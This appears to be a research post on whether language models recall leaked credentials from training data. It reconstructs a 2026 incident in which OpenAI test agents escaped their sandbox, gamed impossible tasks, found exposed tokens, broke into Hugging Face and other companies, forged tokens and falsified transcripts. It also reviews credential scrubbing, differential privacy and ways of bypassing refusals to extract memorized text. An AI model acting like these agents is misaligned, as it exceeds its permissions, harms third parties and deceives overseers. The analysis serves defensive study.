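Demir and colleagues tried to contact owners directly with 9,746 emails. The number of working keys fell from 1,175 to 865 in two weeks, a drop of 26%, and to 660 after about five and a half months. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys but only one key each for the messaging service Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. Some replied that their keys were safe to publish, but several of them did not know how much access the keys gave.

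Reporting a leaked credential to its issuer can be far more effective than contacting its owner. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that prove a website's identity, then emailed 600 organizations. Fewer than 10% responded. When the researchers contacted the certificate authorities instead, the authorities revoked all of the affected certificates.

### Why some still see a risk

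Recalled keys could still be a concern because even a small surviving share of millions of leaked keys is a large number. Ayrey found 19,380 live keys that each appeared in at least ten datasets, so not every heavily copied key is a dead sample, and copying makes memorization more likely. However, a developer may use only one of those datasets or remove the duplicates.

An agent also does not need to know in advance which keys are real, because it can try many of them. Ge and colleagues found that about one plausible key in 23 was real for OpenAI models. If 18% to 42% of the real keys still worked, as for the four services in the table, an agent would need roughly 55 to 125 attempts for each live key, which is little work for a program. But this estimate assumes that recalled keys are as likely to work as other leaked keys, and the first key that works might be a harmless sample. The service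 might also notice the repeated failures.

A third argument is that a model running on someone's own computer can produce keys without a search engine, and no outside company sees the requests. But using a key for an online service still requires a connection to that service, and anyone with ordinary internet access could search for leaked keys instead. An agent that could reach only one service would have more need of recall, but it could use only that service's keys, so it would be much less likely to recall a suitable one.

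The worry is more serious for keys that owners delete but do not revoke, because a model might recall them when an ordinary search would miss them. Within two weeks of Demir and colleagues' emails, about half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the websites, but owners had revoked only about a quarter. The two counts cover slightly different sets of keys, but they suggest that at least a fifth of the keys were gone from their pages and still worked. Old copies of the pages may survive in web archives, and no published study has counted the working keys that a model can recall but an archive search would miss.

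## Where agents got their credentials in real intrusions

Where the source of a credential is publicly known, agents found it on the web, read it from a system they had already entered, or received it from the people running them. The two most detailed reports on the largest case, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, do not mention a model recalling a credential from its training data. However, neither investigation set out to look for this, and the origins of some credentials are still unexplained.

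### The first credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The internal model carried out most of the activity described here. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They got out of their test environment and onto the internet, and shared what they learned on a message board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's services.

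OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, one agent noticed a dataset on the site that might help, but the dataset's owner had to approve each user. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned the other agents and its own test environment as possible sources of a credential. It posted a message about the dataset, and other agents began searching for Hugging Face credentials.

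The first credentials that OpenAI traces to a particular place were for an account at a different company, which hosts software packages and which the report calls Organization 1. On the evening of 9 July, an agent found a user's leaked credentials in a public archive of pastes, which are pieces of text that people post on sharing sites. Within 45 minutes, agents were uploading to the account. They later used it to store files and more credentials.

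At 09:41 the next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens belonging to individual users in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agent confirmed that all of them still worked and allowed the holder to upload and change files, then posted them on the message board. Wijk and colleagues describe what is clearly the same find but count only two working credentials. The reason for the difference is unclear, but according to both reports, the credentials were already exposed when the agent found them.

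The timing is some evidence that the models could not easily recall a working token. Almost 26 hours passed between the first agent's interest in the dataset and the discovery of the tokens. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal model, so any of them could have supplied a token if that model could readily recall one. The agent that found the tokens called them a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH" in its reasoning. This evidence is indirect, though. Finding a token was not a high priority for most of that time, and a model may recall a key only when it sees the text that surrounded it in training.

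### A public dataset can be searched directly

Developers use many of the datasets on Hugging Face to train models, but anyone can also search or download them. The agent that found the 14 tokens read them directly in the dataset and could test them immediately, whether or not any model had learned from that data.

Neither report names the dataset, so it is unclear whether anyone had trained a model on it. Hugging Face also hosts test questions and records of agents' work, and people can leave tokens in those too.

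The same file can therefore create two risks. A model trained on it might memorize a token, and an agent with internet access can read the token directly. The second risk is more immediate because it requires no training. It also applies to the live credentials that Ayrey found in public Hugging Face datasets. If a developer had removed the 14 tokens from its own copy before training a model, the agent would still have found them in the public copy.

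Hugging Face issued these tokens and hosted the dataset that exposed them, so it was in a good position to notice the leak. Its policy was to automatically revoke exposed tokens only for Enterprise customers, which may be why these still worked.

### Credentials from inside the systems

Agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems by combining the 14 tokens, which were not enough on their own, with flaws in the company's software. By about 05:00 on 11 July, they had posted the first credentials for its production systems, which run the live service. Those credentials gave access to more, and over the next two days, according to OpenAI, agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories, private network and messaging system, along with dozens of API keys for outside services.

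Hugging Face's own accounts support Delinea's conclusion that the credentials came from the victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarizes the company's later technical timeline, in which an agent stole a token inside Hugging Face's systems and used it to explore the network further.

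Agents created some credentials themselves. Some services use a secret signing key to make the tokens they accept, and anyone who steals that key can make more. Agents did this with keys from Hugging Face and OpenAI. The tokens were new, so no model could have recalled them, but they worked, unlike invented credentials.

Agents also passed credentials to one another, which makes their origin harder to trace. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a signing key and related files that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used these to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service, which supplies software to its agents. Later that day, agents read 956 secrets from the company's secrets store. Investigators have to trace a shared credential from the file or message where an agent found it back to the first agent that had it.

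Credentials also helped the two companies connect their investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same intruder.

Agents did not use every credential they found. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent noticed email credentials in an outside customer's system that agents had taken over, and asked on the message board whether it should write to a dataset's owner for access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

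### Other accounts and earlier tokens

The agents also used exposed credentials belonging to people other than Hugging Face users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI identified four affected accounts at four other services, two of them with read-only access. The Organization 1 account was presumably one of the four. OpenAI's later technical report describes the outside credentials as publicly exposed, but it names only one specific source for any of them, the paste archive.

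Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task. The agent had controlled web access and tried several kinds of search before turning to Hugging Face, where it used a token that was already public. OpenAI does not say how the agent got this token. On 26 May, other agents with web access found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

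OpenAI itself gave many agents the same login for its package service so that they could install software. The agents used this login to build their first message board and later, by exploiting a software flaw, to obtain administrator credentials. This is the clearest case of a credential that came from a human operator, although OpenAI did not intend these uses.

The origin of another key is unknown. Early on 9 July, an agent posted an API key for CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, with instructions for breaking into a CyberGym system that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. The key could have come from public code, a file in the test environment or a model's memory. The agent may not have needed the key, because OpenAI says the system's entry point did not require a login.

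### Intrusions at other companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, blames a misconfigured test and identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. According to Willison, the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization, and the earliest was in April.

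These facts show that the models got in, but not whether or how they used credentials. An agent can enter a system without a credential, through a software flaw or an unprotected page. The incidents cannot count as evidence for or against recall until the origin of any credentials is known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said a model hacked real systems during testing, and the same limitation applies to that case.

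In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face does not cover that breach, so it does not show whether the agent used a credential.

People also use agents in deliberate attacks. In early June, the security company Sysdig reported a cloud intrusion in which the attacker used an agent. Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 5* (2026) says the attack involved an exposed notebook (a tool for writing and running code in a browser), harvested cloud credentials and a service that stores secrets. This suggests the credentials came from the victim's systems. But a language model writes the tracker's posts, so this summary is weak evidence for the details.

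### Where each credential came from

The table separates the credential origins the reports describe from those that remain uncertain. "Exposed" means that a credential was publicly available, but the agent may not have found it by searching.

| Case | Credential | Origin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, May to July | Shared login | Human operator: OpenAI supplied it | OpenAI |
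| Hugging Face, 13 May | One user token | Exposed, but how the agent got it is not stated | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, 26 May | Six user tokens | Run-time search | OpenAI |
| CyberGym system, 9 July | API key | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Organization 1, 9 July | User credentials | Run-time search: public paste archive | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, 10 July | 14 user tokens | Run-time search: public dataset | OpenAI |
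| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Production credentials | Victim's own systems | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's internal systems, 19 July | Signing key and 956 stored secrets | Victim's own systems, including files left by earlier agents | OpenAI |
| Accounts at other services, July | Credentials for four accounts | Exposed, with a specific place given only for Organization 1 | The Decoder, OpenAI |
| Cloud intrusion reported by Sysdig, June | Cloud credentials | Probably the victim's own systems | Rogue AI Agent Tracker |
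| Anthropic's three incidents | Use of a credential not established | Not established | Anthropic |
| Meta's disclosure | Use of a credential not established | Not established | Axios |
| Medicare portal, June | Use of a credential not established | Not established | Information Age |

None of the credentials whose origin is known were recalled from training data. In OpenAI's report, recall is hardest to rule out for the 13 May token, the CyberGym key and some of the credentials for other services. I would still guess that the agent found the 13 May token by searching, since it had web access and had been searching just before.

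### Why silence about recall is weak evidence

OpenAI's technical report does not name any credential that a model recalled. One reason for caution is that "publicly exposed" describes where a credential was, not how an agent obtained it. A recalled credential could also have been publicly exposed, as were the six keys that Zhao and colleagues obtained. An investigator who finds an agent's token online has shown only that the agent could have found it there.

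Wijk and colleagues used a model to search all of the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people, tampering with records and helping other agents. None of these categories covered credentials that an agent had produced from memory, although the search for attacks on Hugging Face included attempts to find exposed credentials online. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded the May training runs, so it did not cover the token used on 13 May.

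Failed attempts to recall credentials from training data may be especially easy to miss. An agent relying on memory would mostly produce invented or revoked keys, so it might leave only a series of rejected logins. OpenAI says the agents made various other unsuccessful attempts to break into systems, but does not list them all. A report that focuses on successful steps would probably leave out most failed attempts at recall.

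A credential could also enter a model's weights through reinforcement learning, even if it was never in the pretraining corpus. OpenAI says it had trained the internal model during the period when agents had a message board and unintended internet access. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. If an agent found a token by searching and was rewarded for a task in which it used that token, the model might in principle learn the token and later recall it without searching. There is no evidence that this happened, and a random string that appeared in only a few runs would be hard to memorize.

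OpenAI's detailed account of how agents found the tokens they used to get into Hugging Face doesn't mention agents recalling credentials from training data, so recall probably wasn't essential to that intrusion. The omission is much weaker evidence about whether agents tried recalled credentials along the way, or whether they would do so if they could not search.

### What logs would be needed

Investigators would need a complete, ordered record of everything an agent read and wrote to tell whether it recalled a credential from its training data or found it by searching. They could then check where the credential first appeared. If it first appeared in a web page, a file, a message or the operator's instructions, the agent did not need to recall it. If it first appeared in the agent's own reasoning or commands, the agent may have recalled it, invented it or worked it out from other information.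 The issuer's records could then rule out invention.

A text search might miss a credential's first appearance. The July agents often shared files as compressed and encoded fragments, which made up more than a million of the roughly 1.2 million message board entries that Wijk and colleagues analysed. A search would not find a token in one of these files until someone reassembled and decoded the file. Programs can also use a credential without displaying it, for example by reading it from the machine's settings. The investigators would therefore need records of the files and settings that programs read, as well as the agents' transcripts.

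Tracing how credentials passed between agents also requires accurate times. The transcripts OpenAI provided did not give the time of each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated it from clues such as the output of commands that display the date. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. This is accurate enough to follow the main events, but an error of even a few minutes could reverse the apparent order in which two agents obtained a token.

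Gaps in the record are a bigger problem. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their data captured a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' test environments reset, and some transcripts ended early. A recalled credential could have appeared in one of these gaps. An agent could also have read a credential during a gap and used it later, in which case it might look recalled.

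Some agents also falsified parts of their transcripts by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the cases they found were small tests, and the method did not let an agent see output that was missing from its transcript. This kind of falsification is therefore less likely than a gap in the transcript to hide where an agent read a credential, although the researchers could not rule out more sophisticated tampering.

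Logs from the services that agents tried to enter would help identify where the keys used in failed attempts came from. If an agent tried many well-formed keys that the service had never issued, it was probably inventing or misremembering them. Ordinary login records might not be enough, because they do not always include the rejected key. Even a complete list of rejected keys would need to be compared with the agent's transcript, since the agent could have copied fake keys from a website.

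If a credential no longer works, a developer could also test directly whether the model has memorized it, as in *The Secret Sharer*. A positive result would show only memorization, so the developer would still have to check the transcript to see whether the agent had seen the same string elsewhere before using it. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model in the July intrusion because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

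Keeping such detailed records is also risky because they would contain every credential an agent had read, including live ones. Investigators would have to store the records where other agents could not reach them. On 19 July, agents regained access to OpenAI's package service using files that earlier agents had left in storage that anyone on the system could read.

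## Removing credentials from training data

Scrubbing means removing or masking credentials in a corpus before a model trains on it. Its advocates argue that a model cannot recall a credential that was not in its training data. It could produce a random key only by guessing, and the chance of guessing correctly is negligible. Neither prompting nor access to the weights improves that chance, which matters for open models because anyone can download and modify them.

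BigCode, an open research project that trains code models, lets people withdraw their data from The Stack, the dataset it compiled. But removing specific information from trained weights "remains an open technical challenge", according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), so the project masks credentials before training. It also published the masked dataset so other developers can use it without repeating the work.

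### How scrubbing works

The simplest step is to search for known formats, such as the fixed characters at the start of many keys. This is quick even in a huge corpus, but it works poorly for passwords.

A scanner can also look for strings that seem random. It estimates a string's entropy from its mix of characters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The word "password" has 2.75 bits per character, and a 32-character key with no repeated characters has 5. A long hexadecimal string, which uses only 16 symbols, has close to 4, whether it is a secret key or a harmless checksum. This step can therefore find keys in unfamiliar formats, but it cannot distinguish them from harmless strings that look equally random.

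A trained classifier can often tell a secret from a harmless string because it also takes the surrounding code into account. It can learn that a string assigned to a variable called "auth" is more likely to be a secret than one in a list of checksums. According to *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025), Samsung's scanner CredSweeper combines all three steps.

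The developer then either drops the whole file or masks the string by replacing it with a placeholder for a key or password. Masking preserves the rest of the code, but the file still shows a key being put there.

### How accurate the detectors are

BigCode first tried pattern matching. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that it worked reasonably well for email and IP addresses, but leaves better detection of keys, and any detection of passwords, to future work.

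*StarCoder* (2023) describes the trained detector that followed. BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers to label personal information and secrets in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. The workers marked 22,950 items, but only 308 were keys and 598 were passwords. Because these were so few, the researchers had two earlier models label another 18,000 files. They trained the detector first on those labels and then on the human ones.

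Precision is the share of flagged strings that are credentials, and recall is the share of real credentials that the detector flags. The table also includes three scanners that Biringa and Kul list in a comparison on CredData, a public benchmark with 4,583 labelled credentials.

| Detector | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode's patterns | Keys in BigCode's files | 3.6% | 49% |
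| BigCode's trained detector | Keys in BigCode's files | 62% | 81% |
| BigCode's trained detector | Passwords in BigCode's files | 71% | 96% |
| Detect Secrets | CredData | 14% | 38% |
| Git Leaks | CredData | 53% | 24% |
| CredSweeper | CredData | 92% | 81% |

The trained detector was a large improvement. With patterns alone, BigCode would have flagged about 27 harmless strings for every real key. Even so, the detector missed about one key in five. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* gives its accuracy as 90%, using the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). For keys, the score is much lower:

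F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 2 × 0.624 × 0.808 ÷ (0.624 + 0.808) ≈ 0.70

For passwords it is 0.82. The detector reached 90% only on names, email addresses and IP addresses.

Even the lower scores may be too high. The test set contained only 118 keys, so chance alone could have moved recall by about seven percentage points either way. BigCode also chose more than half of the labelled files because an existing scanner or pattern had flagged something in them. Keys in unusual formats were therefore probably underrepresented, which would inflate recall. Keys were also more common in these files than in ordinary code, which would inflate precision. If real keys were half as common and false alarms just as frequent, precision would fall from 62% to about 45%.

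CredSweeper's results need similar caution, because Samsung made both the tool and the benchmark. Biringa and Kul report even better results for their own model, with 99.8% precision and 97.5% recall. But the model, as they describe it, sorts credentials into eight types and has no category for ordinary text. Those figures may therefore measure how well it distinguishes a password from a private key, which is much easier than finding either one in a large body of code.

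Scrubbing takes far less compute than training. BigCode's detector processed 815 gigabytes in 800 GPU-hours, about 0.25% of the 320,256 GPU-hours needed to train the base model.

### What open corpora mask

A detector's recall applies only to the text that developers run it on. For the first StarCoder models, BigCode relied on patterns alone to find keys in GitHub issues, which are bug reports where people sometimes paste credentials. The patterns did not cover passwords. Issues made up about 7% of the training data.

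*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a partial fix. BigCode also ran the trained detector on issues, but did not improve the detector. It masked keys but not passwords in software documentation, and masked only email addresses in scientific papers.

Open corpora, and even editions of the same corpus, still differ in how they handle credentials, as with The Stack's third version and Dolma. A developer who combines several corpora may therefore reintroduce a key that one of them had masked.

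### What gets through

Even a good detector leaves many credentials in a large corpus. If a corpus contains 100,000 credentials and the detector has 90% recall, the number left is:

100,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 10,000

At the 81% recall that BigCode measured for keys, about 19,000 would remain. At its 96% for passwords, about 4,000 would.

Scrubbing would remove nearly all the keys with distinctive formats but miss more of the other credentials. Keys with distinctive formats also make up most of what the large scans for live credentials find. A developer who ran the same scanner on a corpus could therefore remove most of the credentials in those counts, but would still not know how many others were left.

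### The cost of false alarms

Developers could catch more credentials by flagging every suspicious string, but they would also flag more hashes, test keys and documentation samples. If they dropped every flagged file, they could lose a lot of good code. Masking only the flagged strings would lose much less useful data, because a model learns little from the characters of a random hash.

Masking sometimes removes a random-looking value that programmers need exactly, such as the known correct output in a test of encryption software. A model that had seen only a marker in its place could not supply it. Masking sample keys does little harm by comparison, and it might even make leaks easier to study, because many of the apparently real keys that models produce are samples.

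BigCode reduced false alarms by ignoring very short strings and suspected keys that did not look random. These rules also miss some real credentials, such as short passwords.

Research on a different kind of content suggests that developers can tolerate many false alarms. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They deliberately removed too much, dropping 8.4% of the pretraining documents with their strictest filter, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. Removing that much code might do more damage to a coding model, but masking individual strings would remove far less.

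### Removing duplicates

Developers can also reduce memorization by removing repeated text, which doesn't require identifying any credentials. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The researchers also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without duplicates. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different training passages and the second 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

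Deduplication has little downside. It shortens training, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that it does not make models worse at predicting text and sometimes makes them better.

However, deduplication is less suited to credentials than these results suggest. The method that Kandpal and colleagues tested removes only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, and most keys are shorter than that. It would remove a key copied along with the text around it, but not one that a software firm had pasted into many different websites. BigCode removes near-duplicate code files, but it compares whole files, so it can also miss a key that appears in otherwise different files.

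Duplicates also affect how well scrubbing works. Suppose a key appears ten times and a detector has a 90% chance of catching each copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Most such keys would therefore stay in the corpus, but usually with only one or two copies. If keys behave like the passages that Kandpal and colleagues studied, a model would be far less likely to reproduce them. Scrubbing with 90% recall could then prevent more than 90% of leaks of heavily copied keys. But the calculation assumes the detector judges each copy independently. If the copies all appear in identical lines of code, the detector may well miss every one.

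### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single training example. In ordinary training, the program averages the weight changes suggested by a batch of examples. In differentially private training, it first shrinks any unusually large change and then adds random noise to the average. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger protection:

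Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are datasets that differ by one example, M is the training process, and S is any set of possible results.

To apply this to a leaked key, let S be the set of models that would output the key, and let D′ be the dataset without it. A model trained on D′ could output the key only by chance, so the probability on the right is almost zero. The first term remains negligible even when ε is 10 and e^ε is about 22,000. The chance that training on D produces a model that outputs the key is therefore at most about δ, which developers can set very low.

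The differential privacy guarantee applies to a key that appears in one training example. At ε = 10, a second copy in another example multiplies the δ term by about 22,000, which may leave no useful guarantee. Kandpal and colleagues therefore say developers should remove duplicates even if they use differential privacy.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) tested differential privacy on six code models with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 25 recent Python projects, with and without the method, and checked whether it could complete 3,000 snippets from those projects. With ε at 10, the mildest setting they tried, memorization fell by about 70% for software licences, almost 100% for import statements (lines that load other code), and only about 20% for control flow, such as loops and conditions.

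The experiment did not include credentials among its categories. The guarantee is strongest for text that appears only once, so the reduction for keys that appear once would probably be large, but this would need to be tested. The models did not do significantly worse on programming problems, although a comparison of six models could easily miss a modest loss. The experiment covered only fine-tuning on a small dataset, so it does not show what drawbacks differential privacy would have in the pretraining of a leading model.

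### Predicting what a model will memorize

If developers knew which passages a model would memorize, they could remove only those. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned a model once, recorded which passages it memorized, and used the results to train a classifier to predict memorization of new data. The classifier uses measurements from the model before fine-tuning, such as the probability it assigns to a passage and how much a single training step raises that probability.

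The researchers tested this filtering on code from The Stack with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model had memorized 3.72% of the passages. When they first removed the 10% that the classifier ranked most likely to be memorized, the rate fell to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%. The model's scores on five general tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

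The classifier is less useful if a developer wants to remove only a little code. Across three models, the top 1% of flagged code contained only 27% to 33% of the passages that the model later memorized. On ordinary web text, the top 1% contained more than 90%.

Memorization may be even harder to predict for credentials. The memorized passages were on average more repetitive and predictable than the rest, but a random key is neither. The classifier might therefore flag a lot of standard code and miss a file containing an unusual key. The researchers did not test credentials separately and studied only fine-tuning.

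### Removing secrets after training

A developer who discovers a leaked key after training can delete it from the data and retrain the model, which researchers call exact unlearning. This reliably removes the key but is very expensive for a large model. Approximate methods try to remove information without full retraining, but the developer must then show that the key is gone and not just harder to extract. Revoking a single key is usually far simpler than either method.

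Retraining a model without the leaked credentials can also expose other secrets. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this effect in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using image classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures. They measured how easily an attacker could tell that a picture had been in the training data, removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and trained again. Before the removal, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of the training pictures at a very low false-alarm rate. The researchers expected this to fall to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6% because some pictures that had been safe were now exposed.

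Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on encyclopedia text into which they had inserted email addresses, each appearing once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed every address it produced, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the process. The same prompts kept producing new addresses until the fourth round of removal, after which they produced none. The first model had already come close to memorizing the newly exposed addresses.

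This is a good argument against removing only the secrets that a model leaks in tests, but a much weaker one against scrubbing a whole corpus. In the same study, the researchers extracted 283 addresses from a model trained on the full set and 57 from a model trained on half of it. Removing half the addresses before training cut leaks by about 80%, although the reduction was smaller when the model always chose its most probable next token. Removing a random tenth exposed some new addresses, so a light scrub could leave a few people worse off.

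Later training can also make a model reveal a secret that earlier tests missed. The researchers found 177 cases in which a model began to produce an address only after further training on other text. When they removed text containing similar names from that later training, only 10 of the addresses still appeared. Random keys have little in common beyond their opening characters, so the effect is probably weaker for them. It may be stronger for usernames and passwords, which people often build from names.

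### Credentials that an agent finds for itself

Scrubbing training data doesn't stop an agent from using a credential it finds while working. In the closest experiment, again the one on biological knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lacked most of that knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. But they could use the same information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if a search tool had supplied it.

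The analogy is imperfect. Knowledge of biology is spread across many documents, so a model may be able to work out some of what a filter removed, but it cannot work out a random key. Scrubbing should therefore be more complete for keys if the detector finds every copy. A key in a prompt is also easier to use than biological information, because an agent only has to copy it.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, scrubbing the public dataset that exposed the 14 tokens would have removed them from more places than scrubbing OpenAI's training data. It would have taken them off the dataset's public page and kept them out of the training data of any model that later used the dataset. Copies that people had already downloaded would still have contained them.

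## Training models to refuse, compared with scrubbing

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests or actions. Developers could use it to stop a model from outputting a credential it has memorized, or to stop an agent from using a credential without permission. A model might learn only one of these, such as refusing to print any key from its training data while still logging in with a password it found in someone else's files.

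### Declining to output a memorized credential

A developer can add this refusal after pretraining, so it can protect credentials that scrubbing missed. It can also cover passwords and other secrets with no distinctive format, as long as the model can detect that its output would reveal one. It should rarely inconvenience users, because few people have a good reason to ask a model for a stranger's key.

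The weakness of refusal training is that the credential stays in the model's weights. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) compared two OpenAI models that were probably similar, except that OpenAI had trained one further for conversation. The researchers looked for output that matched 50 or more consecutive tokens in a 9-terabyte collection of public text. Such copies made up at least 0.85% of the output from the model without the extra training, but only 0.02% of the chat model's, about 40 times less.

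The researchers found a way to make the chat model abandon its conversational style, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages it had memorized. Some contained a bitcoin address or other random identifiers, so the extra training had not removed strings as unpredictable as an API key. Refusal probably explains only part of the original gap, because a chat model also has fewer occasions to copy when it replies to a message instead of continuing it.

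*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* describes how Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) undid this training in two ways and recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four later commercial models by asking them to continue well-known books, and the results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed the refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the novel. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts and refused to continue after the first chapter, so the researchers recovered only 4%.

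GPT-4.1's refusals protected most of the book, but a key is far shorter than a chapter, so a late refusal would not protect it. However, a famous novel probably appears in training data many more times than almost any key, and most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% of the text or less. The results show that people can get around refusals, but they don't show how many keys people would find that way.

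A model may also fail to recognize that it should refuse. Zhao and colleagues obtained the six keys from deployed models by using a coding prompt, and programmers routinely ask for code that calls an online service. The researchers conclude from their results that work on stricter cleaning of pretraining data is needed.

Refusal training may also fail in agents, because a model trained only to keep keys out of its answers might still put a recalled key into a command without showing it to the user.

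### Declining to use a credential without permission

A rule about using credentials applies whether they came from the model's memory, a public web page or a victim's own files. This matters because, in the real intrusions, every credential whose origin is known came from outside the model.

Developers have begun to publish rules of this kind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is building training exercises that teach models to "stay within their original task and permissions", even after they discover exposed credentials. It also wants agents to ask for clarification or stop when a task turns out to be impossible. That could prevent some searches for credentials, since the July agents began searching when they were stuck. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next major model, describes the limits as those the user sets and those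 the environment implies.

Implied limits are hard to apply. Reading a password from a configuration file and logging in with it is routine if the user has asked the agent to update that system, but it is an intrusion if the file belongs to someone else.

Training a model to refuse unauthorized access might not help when the model wrongly concludes that it has authorization. SecurityWeek describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried to abandon the task, but could not because of a flaw in the test. It then reached a third party's real system, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It used a password stored there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

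Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. In one, a security company installed Claude's code as part of its automated malware checks on software packages. The code took credentials and reached further systems. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped only after the break-in, when it determined that it was in a cloud account "with no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge", the security exercise it was supposed to be doing.

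An agent may also recognize a limit and still cross it. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents noted in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the same board and declined to take part.

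### Why the July intrusion does not test refusal training

OpenAI (2026) says that the models in the Hugging Face intrusion had "reduced cyber refusals" because it wanted to measure their full capabilities. The models also ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The intrusion therefore cannot show that ordinary refusal training fails. OpenAI has reported other cases of its models exceeding the intended limits of tests run by outside organizations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, but those models also had reduced safeguards.

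In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested some of the missing safeguards and found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the company's production system prompt and harness. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions to the model, and a harness is the software that runs it as an agent. Neither changes the model's weights, so the result is little evidence of how well refusal training works. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can also leave both out.

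### Training on unauthorized access earlier

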